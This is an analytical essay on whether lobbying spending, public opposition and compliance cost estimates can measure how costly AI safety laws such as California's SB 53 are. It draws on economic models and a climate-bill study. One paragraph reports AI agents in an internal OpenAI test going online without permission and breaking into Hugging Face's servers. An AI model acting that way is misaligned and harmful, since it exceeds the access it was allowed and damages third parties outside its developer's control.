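# Industry Lobbying and Compliance Cost Estimates as Measures of How Costly AI Safety Rules Are

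## What regulatory bite means and who wants to measure it

Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these rules require a written plan for managing severe risks, some account of each new model's dangers, and a report to officials after a serious incident. But rules with almost the same wording can have very different effects. One may make a company run tests it would have skipped and delay a product for months, while another may only require the company to publish a document that is already on its website.

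An outsider usually cannot tell whether a rule has bite, because the evidence is in companies' internal release schedules, staff rosters and legal memos. So people look instead at how hard firms opposed the rule, how much they spent on lobbying, and estimates of what compliance will cost. Judging how far to trust these substitutes is harder than it looks.

Most of the evidence comes from five texts. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. Its successor SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has what *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*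 (2026) calls "substantially identical text" to SB 53, but adds a shorter reporting deadline and a registration scheme. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks, to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document written with considerable input from AI companies, sets out how a provider can comply with the Act.

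### Bite and the baseline

Regulatory bite is how much a rule forces firms to act differently, at a cost to them, than they would have without it. The definition depends on a baseline, which is what firms already do or would do without the rule. Environmental regulators have long used such baselines. Guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule (EPA 2017), and the agency's later guidelines treat the difference between that world and the world with the rule as the rule's effect (EPA 2024).

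An invented case shows why a law's text alone is a poor guide to its bite. Suppose a law requires every developer to test a new model for 30 days before release, and the three firms it covers already test for 40. The law looks strict but has no bite. If a fourth firm that tests for 10 days enters the market, the same law adds 20 days to each of its releases. Now suppose that competition would have cut the first three firms' testing to 15 days within a year. The law stops them at 30, so its bite is 15 days for each of them. An observer would see three firms testing less than they did before the law passed, and might conclude that it had failed.

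SB 53 is close to the invented case. The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it codified voluntary commitments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill and told legislators that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed. A developer can meet the act's transparency report requirement with its system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

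Anthropic's letter, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill, also contains the best argument that SB 53 still has bite. Anthropic wrote that without a law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. The invented law that stops three firms at 30 days works the same way. The argument is sound but limited, because the act also lets a developer weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law adds to the baseline the awkwardness of explaining the change in public and a fine of up to $1 million for ignoring the framework while it is in force.

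Companies revise these frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to find out whether commitments get stronger or weaker over time and how much of the change goes unannounced. An analyst who uses the 2025 frameworks as a fixed baseline will therefore misjudge the act's bite in later years, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

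A rule also has no bite if it misses the conduct it was meant to cover or if nobody obeys it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gone onto the internet without permission and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a state official told a hearing in August that the episode "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. At the same hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act at all.

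### What a firm has at stake

A firm deciding whether to fight a rule considers everything it stands to gain or lose. This is its stake, and bite is only part of it. Compliance cost, meaning the staff time, fees and other spending above the baseline needed to meet the rule, is the part that officials have worked hardest to define. A costing framework hosted on the website of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, divides it into direct financial costs (roughly, charges payable to the government), administrative costs (paperwork) and substantive costs (changes to the product or the way a firm makes it). The stake also includes liability exposure, which is the fines and damages a firm expects to face weighted by their likelihood, and several things that no costing guide handles well.

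| Part of the stake | Under an AI safety rule | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Engineers and lawyers drafting frameworks and incident reports | Very little for any one firm |
| Outside audits | Fees, and the trouble of giving auditors access | Often whether an audit took place, seldom its price |
| Delay | A release that waits for tests or paperwork | The release date, but not the date without the rule |
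| Liability exposure | Fines and damages, weighted by likelihood | The maximum fine, but not the odds the firm puts on it |
| Disclosure of secrets | Methods or weaknesses that reach rivals or attackers | That a firm blacked out a passage, but not its value |
| Lost sales | Customers or whole markets forgone | A public withdrawal from a market, otherwise nothing |
| Precedent | Stricter or copied rules later on | Only what firms choose to say about it |

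Staff time looks like the easiest of these to count, and researchers can count it across a whole economy. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, scores each occupation by how much of its work consists of regulatory tasks and then adds up the wages. By that measure, compliance accounted for 4.0% of US wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. The method cannot isolate the hours one developer spends on one statute.

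Trade groups' objections to SB 53 fall under several rows of the table. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained to the Assembly committee about quarterly reports on the risks of models used internally, leaks of trade secrets and security information, a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and the bad precedent of special whistleblower rules for a single industry. Only the quarterly reports are plainly a compliance cost, so a forecast based on staff hours and fees would leave out most of these objections.

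A company can also gain from a safety rule. Anthropic praised SB 53 for creating "a level playing field". The commercial logic is that a company already paying for safety work does better when the law puts the same expense on its competitors. Such a company may support a rule with real bite, as long as the new costs fall on others.

### Three proxies that can disagree

Outsiders cannot observe a rule's bite directly, so they need a proxy, something observable that stands in for it. The three main candidates are public opposition, political spending and estimated compliance cost. Public opposition includes letters to legislators, testimony and registered positions on a bill. Political spending appears in lobbying disclosures and campaign finance records, and is more informative when compared with a firm's size or its usual lobbying. Estimated compliance cost is a forecast, usually in hours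 and fees, from a government, a consultant or the companies themselves.

Wiener made the case for the first of these in February 2026, when he told a Washington conference that opposition to a bill shows it is "actually doing something" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). OpenAI and similar companies had voiced concerns about SB 53, but Wiener's own office had presented the bill as codifying what such companies had already promised to do. His remark and his office's description are consistent only if the companies objected to something other than the cost of keeping those promises, such as liability exposure, precedent, or the few clauses that did ask for something new. The actual reason cannot be identified from the opposition alone.

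The proxies can also give conflicting results in other ways. A rule that requires one short form but exposes companies to unlimited damages would get a low cost estimate and strong opposition. A rule that requires expensive tests the largest developers already run might get a high estimate, if the estimator fails to subtract what they already spend, but no complaints from those developers. A company can also stay quiet in public while its trade association lobbies against a rule, so its public position suggests the rule is not costly while the association's spending suggests that it is.

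### Who wants the measure

Legislators need a measure of regulatory bite because they have to choose between drafts, and the people who know most about a draft's cost are the ones who will pay it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models and let outsiders check it. That would help with the baseline, but nobody can publish what firms would have done without the rule.

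Researchers want to measure regulatory bite so that they can study its effects, such as whether strict rules drive away investment or jobs. In *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, Brunel and Levinson (2016) argued that the obstacles are conceptual as well as a matter of missing data. One is multidimensionality, meaning that rules differ in many respects at once. The two American acts are an example. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its program and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. California protects whistleblowers, and New York's act does not address them. Nobody can say which act is stricter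 without first deciding how to weigh differences such as a shorter reporting deadline and whistleblower protection. Brunel and Levinson also listed industrial composition, which has a parallel in AI. The same rule will cost more in a place whose developers test little than in one whose developers test a lot, so high compliance spending need not mean a strict rule.

A government that fears a rival's AI program could use a measure of regulatory bite to judge whether the rival's safety rules show real concern or exist for display. The rules bind companies, but foreign officials may not distinguish much between the companies and the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, points out that rivals may believe Washington has close links to its AI developers even where few exist.

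### Costly signals

Any government can announce that it takes AI risk seriously, so the announcement is weak evidence that it does. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because it would be too costly for a sender without that intent. A safety rule with no bite is not a costly signal, since a government indifferent to AI risk could pass it as easily as a worried one.

*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies costly signaling to AI and describes four mechanisms by which a signal can carry a cost. The mechanisms come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), in which the political scientist Kai Quek derived them by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

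A sender ties its hands when it will incur a cost later only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models, where a sender that backs out loses face at home or abroad. Sunk costs are incurred at the start and cannot be recovered; CSET lists licensing and registration requirements and heavy spending on test facilities. Installment costs come later regardless of what the sender does, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centers. Quek illustrates the difference with a nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters has already spent the money, but the shelters reduce the cost of carrying out a threat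 to fight. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect.

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down. The looser definition above covers all four kinds of signal.

Quek also tested whether people respond to such signals. In December 2017, American adults recruited online (1,707 in total) read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each saw one mechanism at one of three cost levels (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale) and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only at the high cost. Reducible costs raised credibility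 even at the low level. If officials judge regulation the same way, a rule with a little bite may persuade a rival no better than a rule with none. It is very uncertain that officials do, because the participants were members of the public judging a threat between two unnamed countries.

Another problem is that companies bear most of the direct cost of an AI safety rule, whereas in Quek's experiments the country that sends the signal bears its cost. The government is affected indirectly, through political trouble with an industry it may want to grow. CSET cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. Observers can also judge the same signal differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made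 a country look more resolved. But how credible the politicians found a signal varied a good deal with their views on foreign policy, and less with their military or political experience.

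## What models of lobbying say spending reveals

A company that expects a bill to cost it $500 million should be willing to pay more to stop it than a company that expects to lose $5 million. The case for using lobbying spending as a proxy for a rule's cost rests on this reasoning, which has some empirical support. Rode's study of the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010, found that firms spent more on lobbying when the bill's estimated effect on their value was larger. But a firm's spending also depends on other factors, which outsiders usually cannot see.

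### One firm and one bill

Suppose a firm will lose L dollars if a bill passes, so that L is its stake. If it spends x dollars on lobbying, the bill's chance of passing falls by a·ln(1 + x/k), where ln is the natural logarithm. The number a stands for how winnable the fight is. The number k, in dollars, sets how much money it takes before returns start to fall off. The logarithm is a convenient way to represent diminishing returns, since a firm's first meeting with a committee's staff probably does more for it than its fiftieth. (The formula only makes sense while the fall is smaller than the chance the bill had to begin with.)

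The firm's expected gain from lobbying is the fall in the bill's chance of passing, times the loss it would avoid, minus what it spends:

a·ln(1 + x/k)·L − x

A sensible firm keeps spending until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. The last dollar brings back aL/(k + x), and setting this equal to 1 gives

x = aL − k

If aL is smaller than k, even the first dollar spent on lobbying returns less than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing. The table gives results for k = $1 million.

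| How winnable (a) | Stake (L) | Spending (x) | Fall in the bill's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $50 million | $0 | none |
| 0.02 | $100 million | $1 million | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.02 | $500 million | $9 million | 4.6 percentage points |
| 0.04 | $500 million | $19 million | 12.0 percentage points |

Spending rises with the stake, as the simple argument implies, but not in proportion to it. A firm with $500 million at stake spends nine times as much as one with $100 million at stake, and a firm that spends nothing may still have up to $50 million at stake.

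The last two rows show a bigger problem. To infer the stake from spending, an outsider has to compute L = (x + k)/a, which requires knowing a. Spending of $9 million implies a $500 million stake if a is 0.02 and a $250 million stake if a is 0.04. An observer who sees spending of $19 million and assumes that a is 0.02 when it is 0.04 will put the stake at $1 billion, twice its true size. Comparing bills raises the same problem. A strict bill with a safe majority may attract less spending than a mild one whose passage is uncertain, because money spent against the strict bill would be wasted.

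Even an observer who got L exactly right would have measured the firm's stake and not the rule's bite.

### When several firms face the same bill

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. If lobbying defeats a bill, every firm the bill would have covered is better off, including those that paid nothing toward the lobbying. Each firm therefore has a reason to free ride by letting the others pay. Olson expected small groups to organize more easily than large ones, and the largest members of a group to pay more than their share.

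The spending model gives the same results. Suppose five firms each have $100 million at stake, the effect on the bill depends on their total spending, a is still 0.02, and k is still $1 million. Each firm counts only its own $100 million when deciding whether to spend another dollar, so the firms stop when their total reaches $1 million, which is what one of them would have spent alone. A single company with the whole $500 million at stake would have spent $9 million.

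Lobbying spending is more misleading when firms have uneven stakes. Suppose a bill would cost one firm $300 million and four others $50 million each. The large firm spends $5 million on lobbying and the rest spend nothing. Someone reading each company's disclosures would think the four had no objection to the bill, although it would cost them $200 million in total. At the extreme, a hundred firms with $40 million each at stake would spend nothing to prevent a combined loss of $4 billion.

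Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem. If members pay dues according to their stakes and the association acts for all of them, spending goes back up to $9 million. But the association reports that money together with its spending on other bills, and the companies' own reports still show little.

Free riding also affects what firms lobby for. *Allocating Lobbying Resources between Private and Collective Rents*, a game-theoretic study of how firms divide their lobbying among political goals, distinguishes gains to one firm from gains shared by a group. Firms free ride only on shared gains. A firm that wants an exemption for itself, worth $100 million, will spend the full $1 million on it, as much as the five firms above spend in total to stop a bill that would cost them $500 million. Spending therefore gives too much weight to narrow exemptions relative to the burden of the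 whole bill.

Free riding makes lobbying spending understate what a group of firms has at stake, especially when the group is large. Laws on frontier developers cover only a handful of companies, while a rule on every business that uses AI to screen job applicants would cover thousands. If both imposed the same total cost, the frontier law would probably draw more lobbying, and an observer who looked only at spending would wrongly conclude that it cost more.

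### Firms that gain from a costly rule

The model so far assumes that a firm wants to stop any rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed when this assumption fails. The paper is about antitrust law and the ways a dominant firm can hurt competitors without cutting its own prices. One of its examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

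The model has one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small competitors that follow it. A rule that raises every firm's costs makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much the rule adds to the small firms' costs and how readily customers stop buying in response. If customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the dominant firm gains nothing.

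For example, suppose a safety rule adds $1 per unit to the leader's average cost and $4 to its small rivals' cost of making each additional unit, and the price rises by $2. The leader now earns $1 more on every unit it sells, so it should lobby for the rule even though the rule raises every firm's costs.

Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits even when it raises all firms' costs equally. For this to happen, new firms must find it hard to enter, customers must be fairly insensitive to price, and the rule must add more to the cost of an additional unit than to the average cost. Such an industry might not oppose a costly rule.

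In the spending model, L becomes the developer's compliance costs minus its expected gain from weaker competition. A developer facing $100 million in compliance costs that expects to gain $80 million has a net stake of $20 million, too small to be worth any lobbying. If it expects to gain $200 million, it will spend $1 million lobbying for the bill. In the first case, spending understates the compliance costs. In the second, an observer who totals the spending on the bill without checking which side it was on will count support as opposition.

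Regulators had seen this behavior in practice. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, recalled that after he joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws shut down their legal competition. Yandle also cites a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions of London cloth, which suited the London weavers.

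He added that firms can change their minds. A company may welcome a rule that protects its technology, then lobby against the same rule once the technology is obsolete and the rule gets in its way.

The evidence for the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is mostly testimony. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist who worked in government, relies on the same kind of personal experience. There is also reason to expect firms to use regulation against rivals less in frontier AI than in, say, cloth. Laws on frontier developers usually apply only above a threshold of computing power, so a large developer could use them to burden other large developers that spend less on safety, but not its smallest rivals.

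### Why there is so little money in politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies and other donors put so little money into American politics when the government decides so much. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million, while public spending and regulatory costs ran to hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) took up the question with data from the 2000 elections. The table compares several industries' political giving with the value of a government program that mattered to them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

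| Industry | Political giving, 2000 | Value of the program | Giving per $1,000 of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement | $0.10 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | $0.15 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about $1.30 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | $19.80 |

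Legal limits do not explain why the sums are so small. Companies, unions and other groups donate through political action committees (PACs). Only 4 percent of PAC contributions to House and Senate candidates were at or near the legal maximum, and 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC.

A better explanation is that donations achieve little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the money had no statistically significant effect, or legislators who received more of it were less likely to vote as the donors wanted. Their own analysis found no detectable effect of business or labor contributions after controlling for each legislator's usual voting pattern.

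In the spending model, a is tiny for campaign donations. A firm never spends more than the fraction a of its stake, so its donations can be small even when its stake is enormous. Treating a dollar of spending as roughly a dollar of stake would underestimate the stake, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

The table suggests that the ratio of spending to stake differs across industries, so spending may not rank the stakes correctly. Oil and gas companies gave almost 200 times as much per $1,000 at stake as defense contractors. Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because oil and gas companies' donations also serve their interests in taxes, drilling permits and pollution rules. Comparing AI companies' spending with that of other industries raises the same difficulty.

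Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign giving is mostly a form of consumption, closer to giving to charity than to investing. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in donations that averaged around $115. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending grew roughly in line with personal income, and the size of the state's budget made no difference after accounting for income. If that is right, total campaign money reflects how rich donors are more than what they stand to lose. The finding applies less to companies, which Ansolabehere and colleagues acknowledge tend to give like investors.

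Lobbying is probably a better proxy than donations for how costly a rule is, because interest groups spend far more on it. In 1997 and 1998 they spent $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs. Even so, the sums are small. *Informational lobbying* (Lerner, 2020) noted that the American car industry spent $70 million on lobbying, while the market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019. That comparison exaggerates the puzzle of why companies spend so little, because no likely rule would wipe out the whole market. The right comparison is with the part of the market that a rule could affect.

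### Lobbying as help for allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying is usually not a purchase, although Tullock's puzzle treats it as one. Researchers had known since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is an odd way to buy votes or change minds. The price of a vote also looked oddly low. One careful study they discuss implied that farm groups had won votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving each legislator an extra $180.

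Hall and Deardorff start from the fact that legislators are short of time and staff. A member who dislikes a bill still has to find flaws in it, draft amendments and round up colleagues while working on a dozen other issues. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and some of the labor, which lets the member do more about the bill without changing the member's opinion of it. Hall and Deardorff claimed only that attempts to change legislators' preferences are relatively uncommon, not that all lobbying works this way.

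If they are right, spending depends on how many useful allies a firm has as well as on how much it stands to lose. Suppose a is 0.01 for a firm with few allies in the legislature and 0.02 for a well-connected one. On a stake of $500 million, the first firm spends $4 million and the second spends $9 million. Spending then understates the stakes of companies that are new to politics. It can also rise over several years with no change in the rules, because a young company gains allies over time.

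The habit of lobbying allies does not prove the theory, however, because another model would produce the same pattern of meetings. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) models interest groups as giving information to friendly legislators, who use it to persuade less friendly colleagues. The choice between the two explanations matters little for interpreting spending records, since connections affect spending in both. Awad and Minaudier (2025) wrote in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* that it is unclear what researchers can infer from lobbying expenditures about interest groups' strategies, because the value of access is poorly understood.

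### Lobbying as information, and as bluff

Lobbying may also work by informing legislators. A company knows roughly what a bill would cost it, and a legislator does not. If lobbying is expensive, the legislator might infer that only a company with a real problem would pay for it.

Jan Potters and Frans van Winden formally modeled this idea in 1992. In such models, a separating equilibrium is one where only groups with a genuine case lobby, so the legislator can trust that a group that lobbies has one. In a pooling equilibrium, groups behave the same way whether or not they have a case, and the legislator learns nothing. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some groups lobby only part of the time, and the legislator learns a little. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014) proved in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)* that the original paper had missed a semi-separating equilibrium for the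 case where lobbying is moderately expensive and the legislator already leans the group's way. An observer who sees only the spending cannot tell which equilibrium produced it.

Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, modeled how much bluffing to expect from lobbyists. A politician wants to know whether voters favor a change in policy. A lobbyist knows the answer but wants the change regardless, and the politician can check the lobbyist's claim at a cost. The model works much the same way if the politician wants to know whether a safety bill would be ruinously expensive, and the lobbyist works for a company that wants to kill the bill either way.

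In Rasmusen's model, the legislator cannot always believe lobbyists, because then every company would lobby. Checking every claim does not work either, because companies would stop making false ones and the checks would be wasted. In equilibrium, companies with a true case always lobby, companies with a false one sometimes do, and the legislator sometimes checks. Rasmusen's formulas imply that the share of lobbying campaigns that are bluffs equals the cost of checking divided by the damage that a wrong decision would do to the legislator. If checking costs a fifth as much as a mistake, one campaign in five is a bluff. The equilibrium holds only while checking costs no more than half as much as a mistake, so up to half of campaigns can be bluffs.

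In this model, a company that exaggerates the cost of a rule spends exactly as much on lobbying as an honest one, because spending less would expose the exaggeration. Observers therefore can't tell from the amount spent which company is honest, and they will overestimate what rules cost if they take all lobbying at face value. The problem is probably serious for frontier AI, because legislators would find it hard to check a developer's claims without access to its staffing and release plans.

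A company's silence, however, is very informative in Rasmusen's model, because every company with a true case lobbies. That conclusion depends on the model having only one lobbyist, who can gain only by winning the change. Outside the model, a company may stay silent because it has no hope of winning, because a competitor will pay for the lobbying, or because it expects the rule to hurt a competitor more.

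### The incentive to exaggerate

In all these models, firms lobby to win the fight over a bill. A firm that knows legislators and others treat its opposition as a measure of cost has another reason to spend, because appearing to face heavy costs may win it a softer bill, a longer deadline or a more sympathetic regulator.

The spending model needs only one change to include this. Suppose each dollar of lobbying also brings the firm b dollars of benefit by making the rule look expensive, with b less than 1. The firm now spends

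x = aL/(1 − b) − k

With a at 0.02, k at $1 million and b at 0.2, a firm with $500 million at stake spends $11.5 million instead of $9 million. An observer using the original formula will estimate its stake at $625 million, which is 25 percent too high. The firm with $50 million at stake, which previously spent nothing, now spends $250,000.

An observer who knew b could correct for it, and firms would then be paying for exaggeration that misled nobody. The correction fails if b differs between firms by amounts the observer does not know. A company with many sympathetic officials to impress would then look more burdened than an otherwise identical company without them.

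A company can also have an incentive to lobby less. Wiener's view that opposition shows a bill is doing something gives his allies a reason to hold firm when companies complain, so a company dealing mainly with legislators like him would do better to keep quiet. In that case, b is negative. At b = −0.25, the firm with $500 million at stake spends $7 million, and the observer's estimate drops to $400 million.

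A firm has to spend money to exaggerate through lobbying, which limits how far it will go. The limits on exaggeration are weaker for the other two proxies, because a company can write an angry letter to a committee in an afternoon and a consultant can double a cost estimate by changing one assumption.

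## Lobbying compared with market estimates of a rule's cost

To test whether firms with more at stake spend more on lobbying, a researcher needs a measure of the stakes that does not come from lobbying. Share prices can supply one, because investors lose money if they misjudge how a law will affect a company. The closest thing to a direct test of lobbying as a proxy for these stakes is Meng and Rode (2019), *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. It used share prices to estimate what listed companies stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, then compared the estimates with what the same companies had spent on lobbying.

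The bill would have capped most US greenhouse gas emissions from 2012, lowered the cap over time and let companies trade emission permits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on a similar bill in July 2010. Since it never became law, nobody could measure its cost afterward. Gabbatiss (2019) reported in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* that Meng and Rode also wanted to avoid relying on companies' own statements, which may be unreliable.

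### From betting odds to a firm's stake

An event study measures how far a share moves on the day of some news, beyond what the rest of the market would explain. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

abnormal return = R − α − β·M

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. The numbers α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market, and analysts estimate them from about a year of earlier returns.

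The method works badly for a bill because investors learn about it gradually, so by the day of a vote the share price already includes part of the expected effect. If the bill then fails, the full effect never appears. Meng and Rode addressed this problem with a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen. If a contract pays $1 when a bill passes and trades at 40 cents, bettors think the bill has roughly a 40 percent chance of passing.

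Suppose a company is worth $10 billion if a bill fails and $9.8 billion if it passes. If the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing, investors should value the company at $9.94 billion, the average of the two values weighted by the odds. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the value drops to $9.9 billion, a fall of $40 million, or 0.4 percent. This fall understates the bill's cost to the company because the odds rose by only 20 points. Dividing 0.4 percent by 0.2 gives the full cost, which is 2 percent of the company's value, or $200 million.

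In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng (2014) applied this method to more than 5,000 US-listed companies. The odds came from the betting site Intrade, which offered a contract on whether a federal cap-and-trade system would become law by the end of 2010. For each company, Meng measured the change in share price over two-day intervals, removed the part explained by general market movements, and estimated how much of the rest was associated with changes in the odds. The estimates implied that the bill would have cost listed companies about $150 billion in total, or 1 percent of their market value. The total ranged from $120 billion to $190 billion depending on how Meng defined normal market movements.

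The weak point is the betting market's tiny size. Over 20 months, 143 traders exchanged contracts worth $190,000, and one of them bought 38 percent of the contracts. Meng got similar results after dropping the days when the two largest traders were active. The total estimated from the five days with the most important political news was also similar, at $160 billion, but much less precise.

A more convincing check used the bill's offer of free permits to manufacturers in industries with energy costs above 5 percent of output. In Meng's estimates, companies just above that line did about 6 percentage points better than companies just below it. Investors seem to have known the bill well enough to account for the permit rule when pricing shares.

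### How closely spending followed the stake

American lobbyists must file reports that name the client, the issues and the amount paid. Meng found 459 companies whose reports cited Waxman–Markey or a related bill, and 234 of them had listed shares. Companies that spent more had larger expected gains or losses, but far from proportionally larger. Spending 1 percent more went with a 0.36 percent larger gain among companies that investors expected to gain, and a 0.45 percent larger loss among those they expected to lose. On average, a company that spent ten times as much as another had an expected gain or loss only two to three times as large.

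The spending model also implies that stakes rise more slowly than spending, though the gap is smaller there. Part of the difference may come from poor data, because a lobbying report gives one total for all the issues it lists, and Meng counted the whole amount whenever a report mentioned the bill. Random errors in measuring spending make its association with the stake look weaker than it is.

The total also depends on what is counted. Meng's 2014 count of lobbying on the climate bill came to $1.5 billion. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, which Meng published five years later, put it at just over $700 million, about 14 percent of all lobbying in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how much companies spent lobbying on a particular AI bill face the same problem with the same kind of report.

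Meng and Rode's 2019 paper also found the association. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, emLab, reports that the association differed between expected winners and expected losers, which Meng's earlier paper had not detected. An earlier version of the 2019 paper, listed among Rode's publications, estimated an average return of more than 400 percent on lobbying over the bill. So the stakes were several times larger than the spending, as in the spending model.

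Some of the association may exist because lobbying changes a company's stake in the rule. Meng interpreted the association as a return on lobbying, with companies that spend more getting better terms, such as extra free permits. If so, spending is a less reliable guide to what the rule would have cost a company without lobbying.

The association also covers only companies that lobbied, and most did not. Meng estimated significant losses in finance and real estate, but in a separate dataset covering 2006 to 2009, banks lobbied on climate policy in only 1.5 percent of the years observed and real estate companies in 2.2 percent. They probably lobbied so little because each company's share of the loss was too small to justify it.

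### Winners lobbied as well as losers

Many of the biggest spenders stood to gain from the bill. Gabbatiss lists General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E among the expected winners, and Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers. He reports that the two sides spent comparable sums. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports however that the winners outspent the losers. If it is right, treating all of the listed companies' lobbying as opposition would misread more than half of the spending.

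About half of the companies that lobbied on the bill had no listed shares, so Meng's 2014 paper inferred the size of their stakes from their lobbying spending. An outsider would want to use lobbying spending the same way. But the spending didn't show whether a company expected to gain or lose, so Meng could say only that the total cost to all firms lay between $70 billion and $240 billion. The range was this wide even though Meng had already estimated the listed companies' losses from share prices.

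Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passage from 55 percent to 42 percent, because firms that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. The 55 percent is an estimate from a game-theoretic model in which firms lobby for their own benefit, so it is less certain than the association between spending and share prices. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, notes that Meng and Rode could not be certain how other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, affected the bill.

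If opponents were more effective, spending is harder to interpret even for someone who knows which side each company took. A million dollars spent against Waxman–Markey would then imply a smaller stake than a million dollars spent for it, just as a given amount of spending implies a smaller stake when a fight is more winnable in the spending model.

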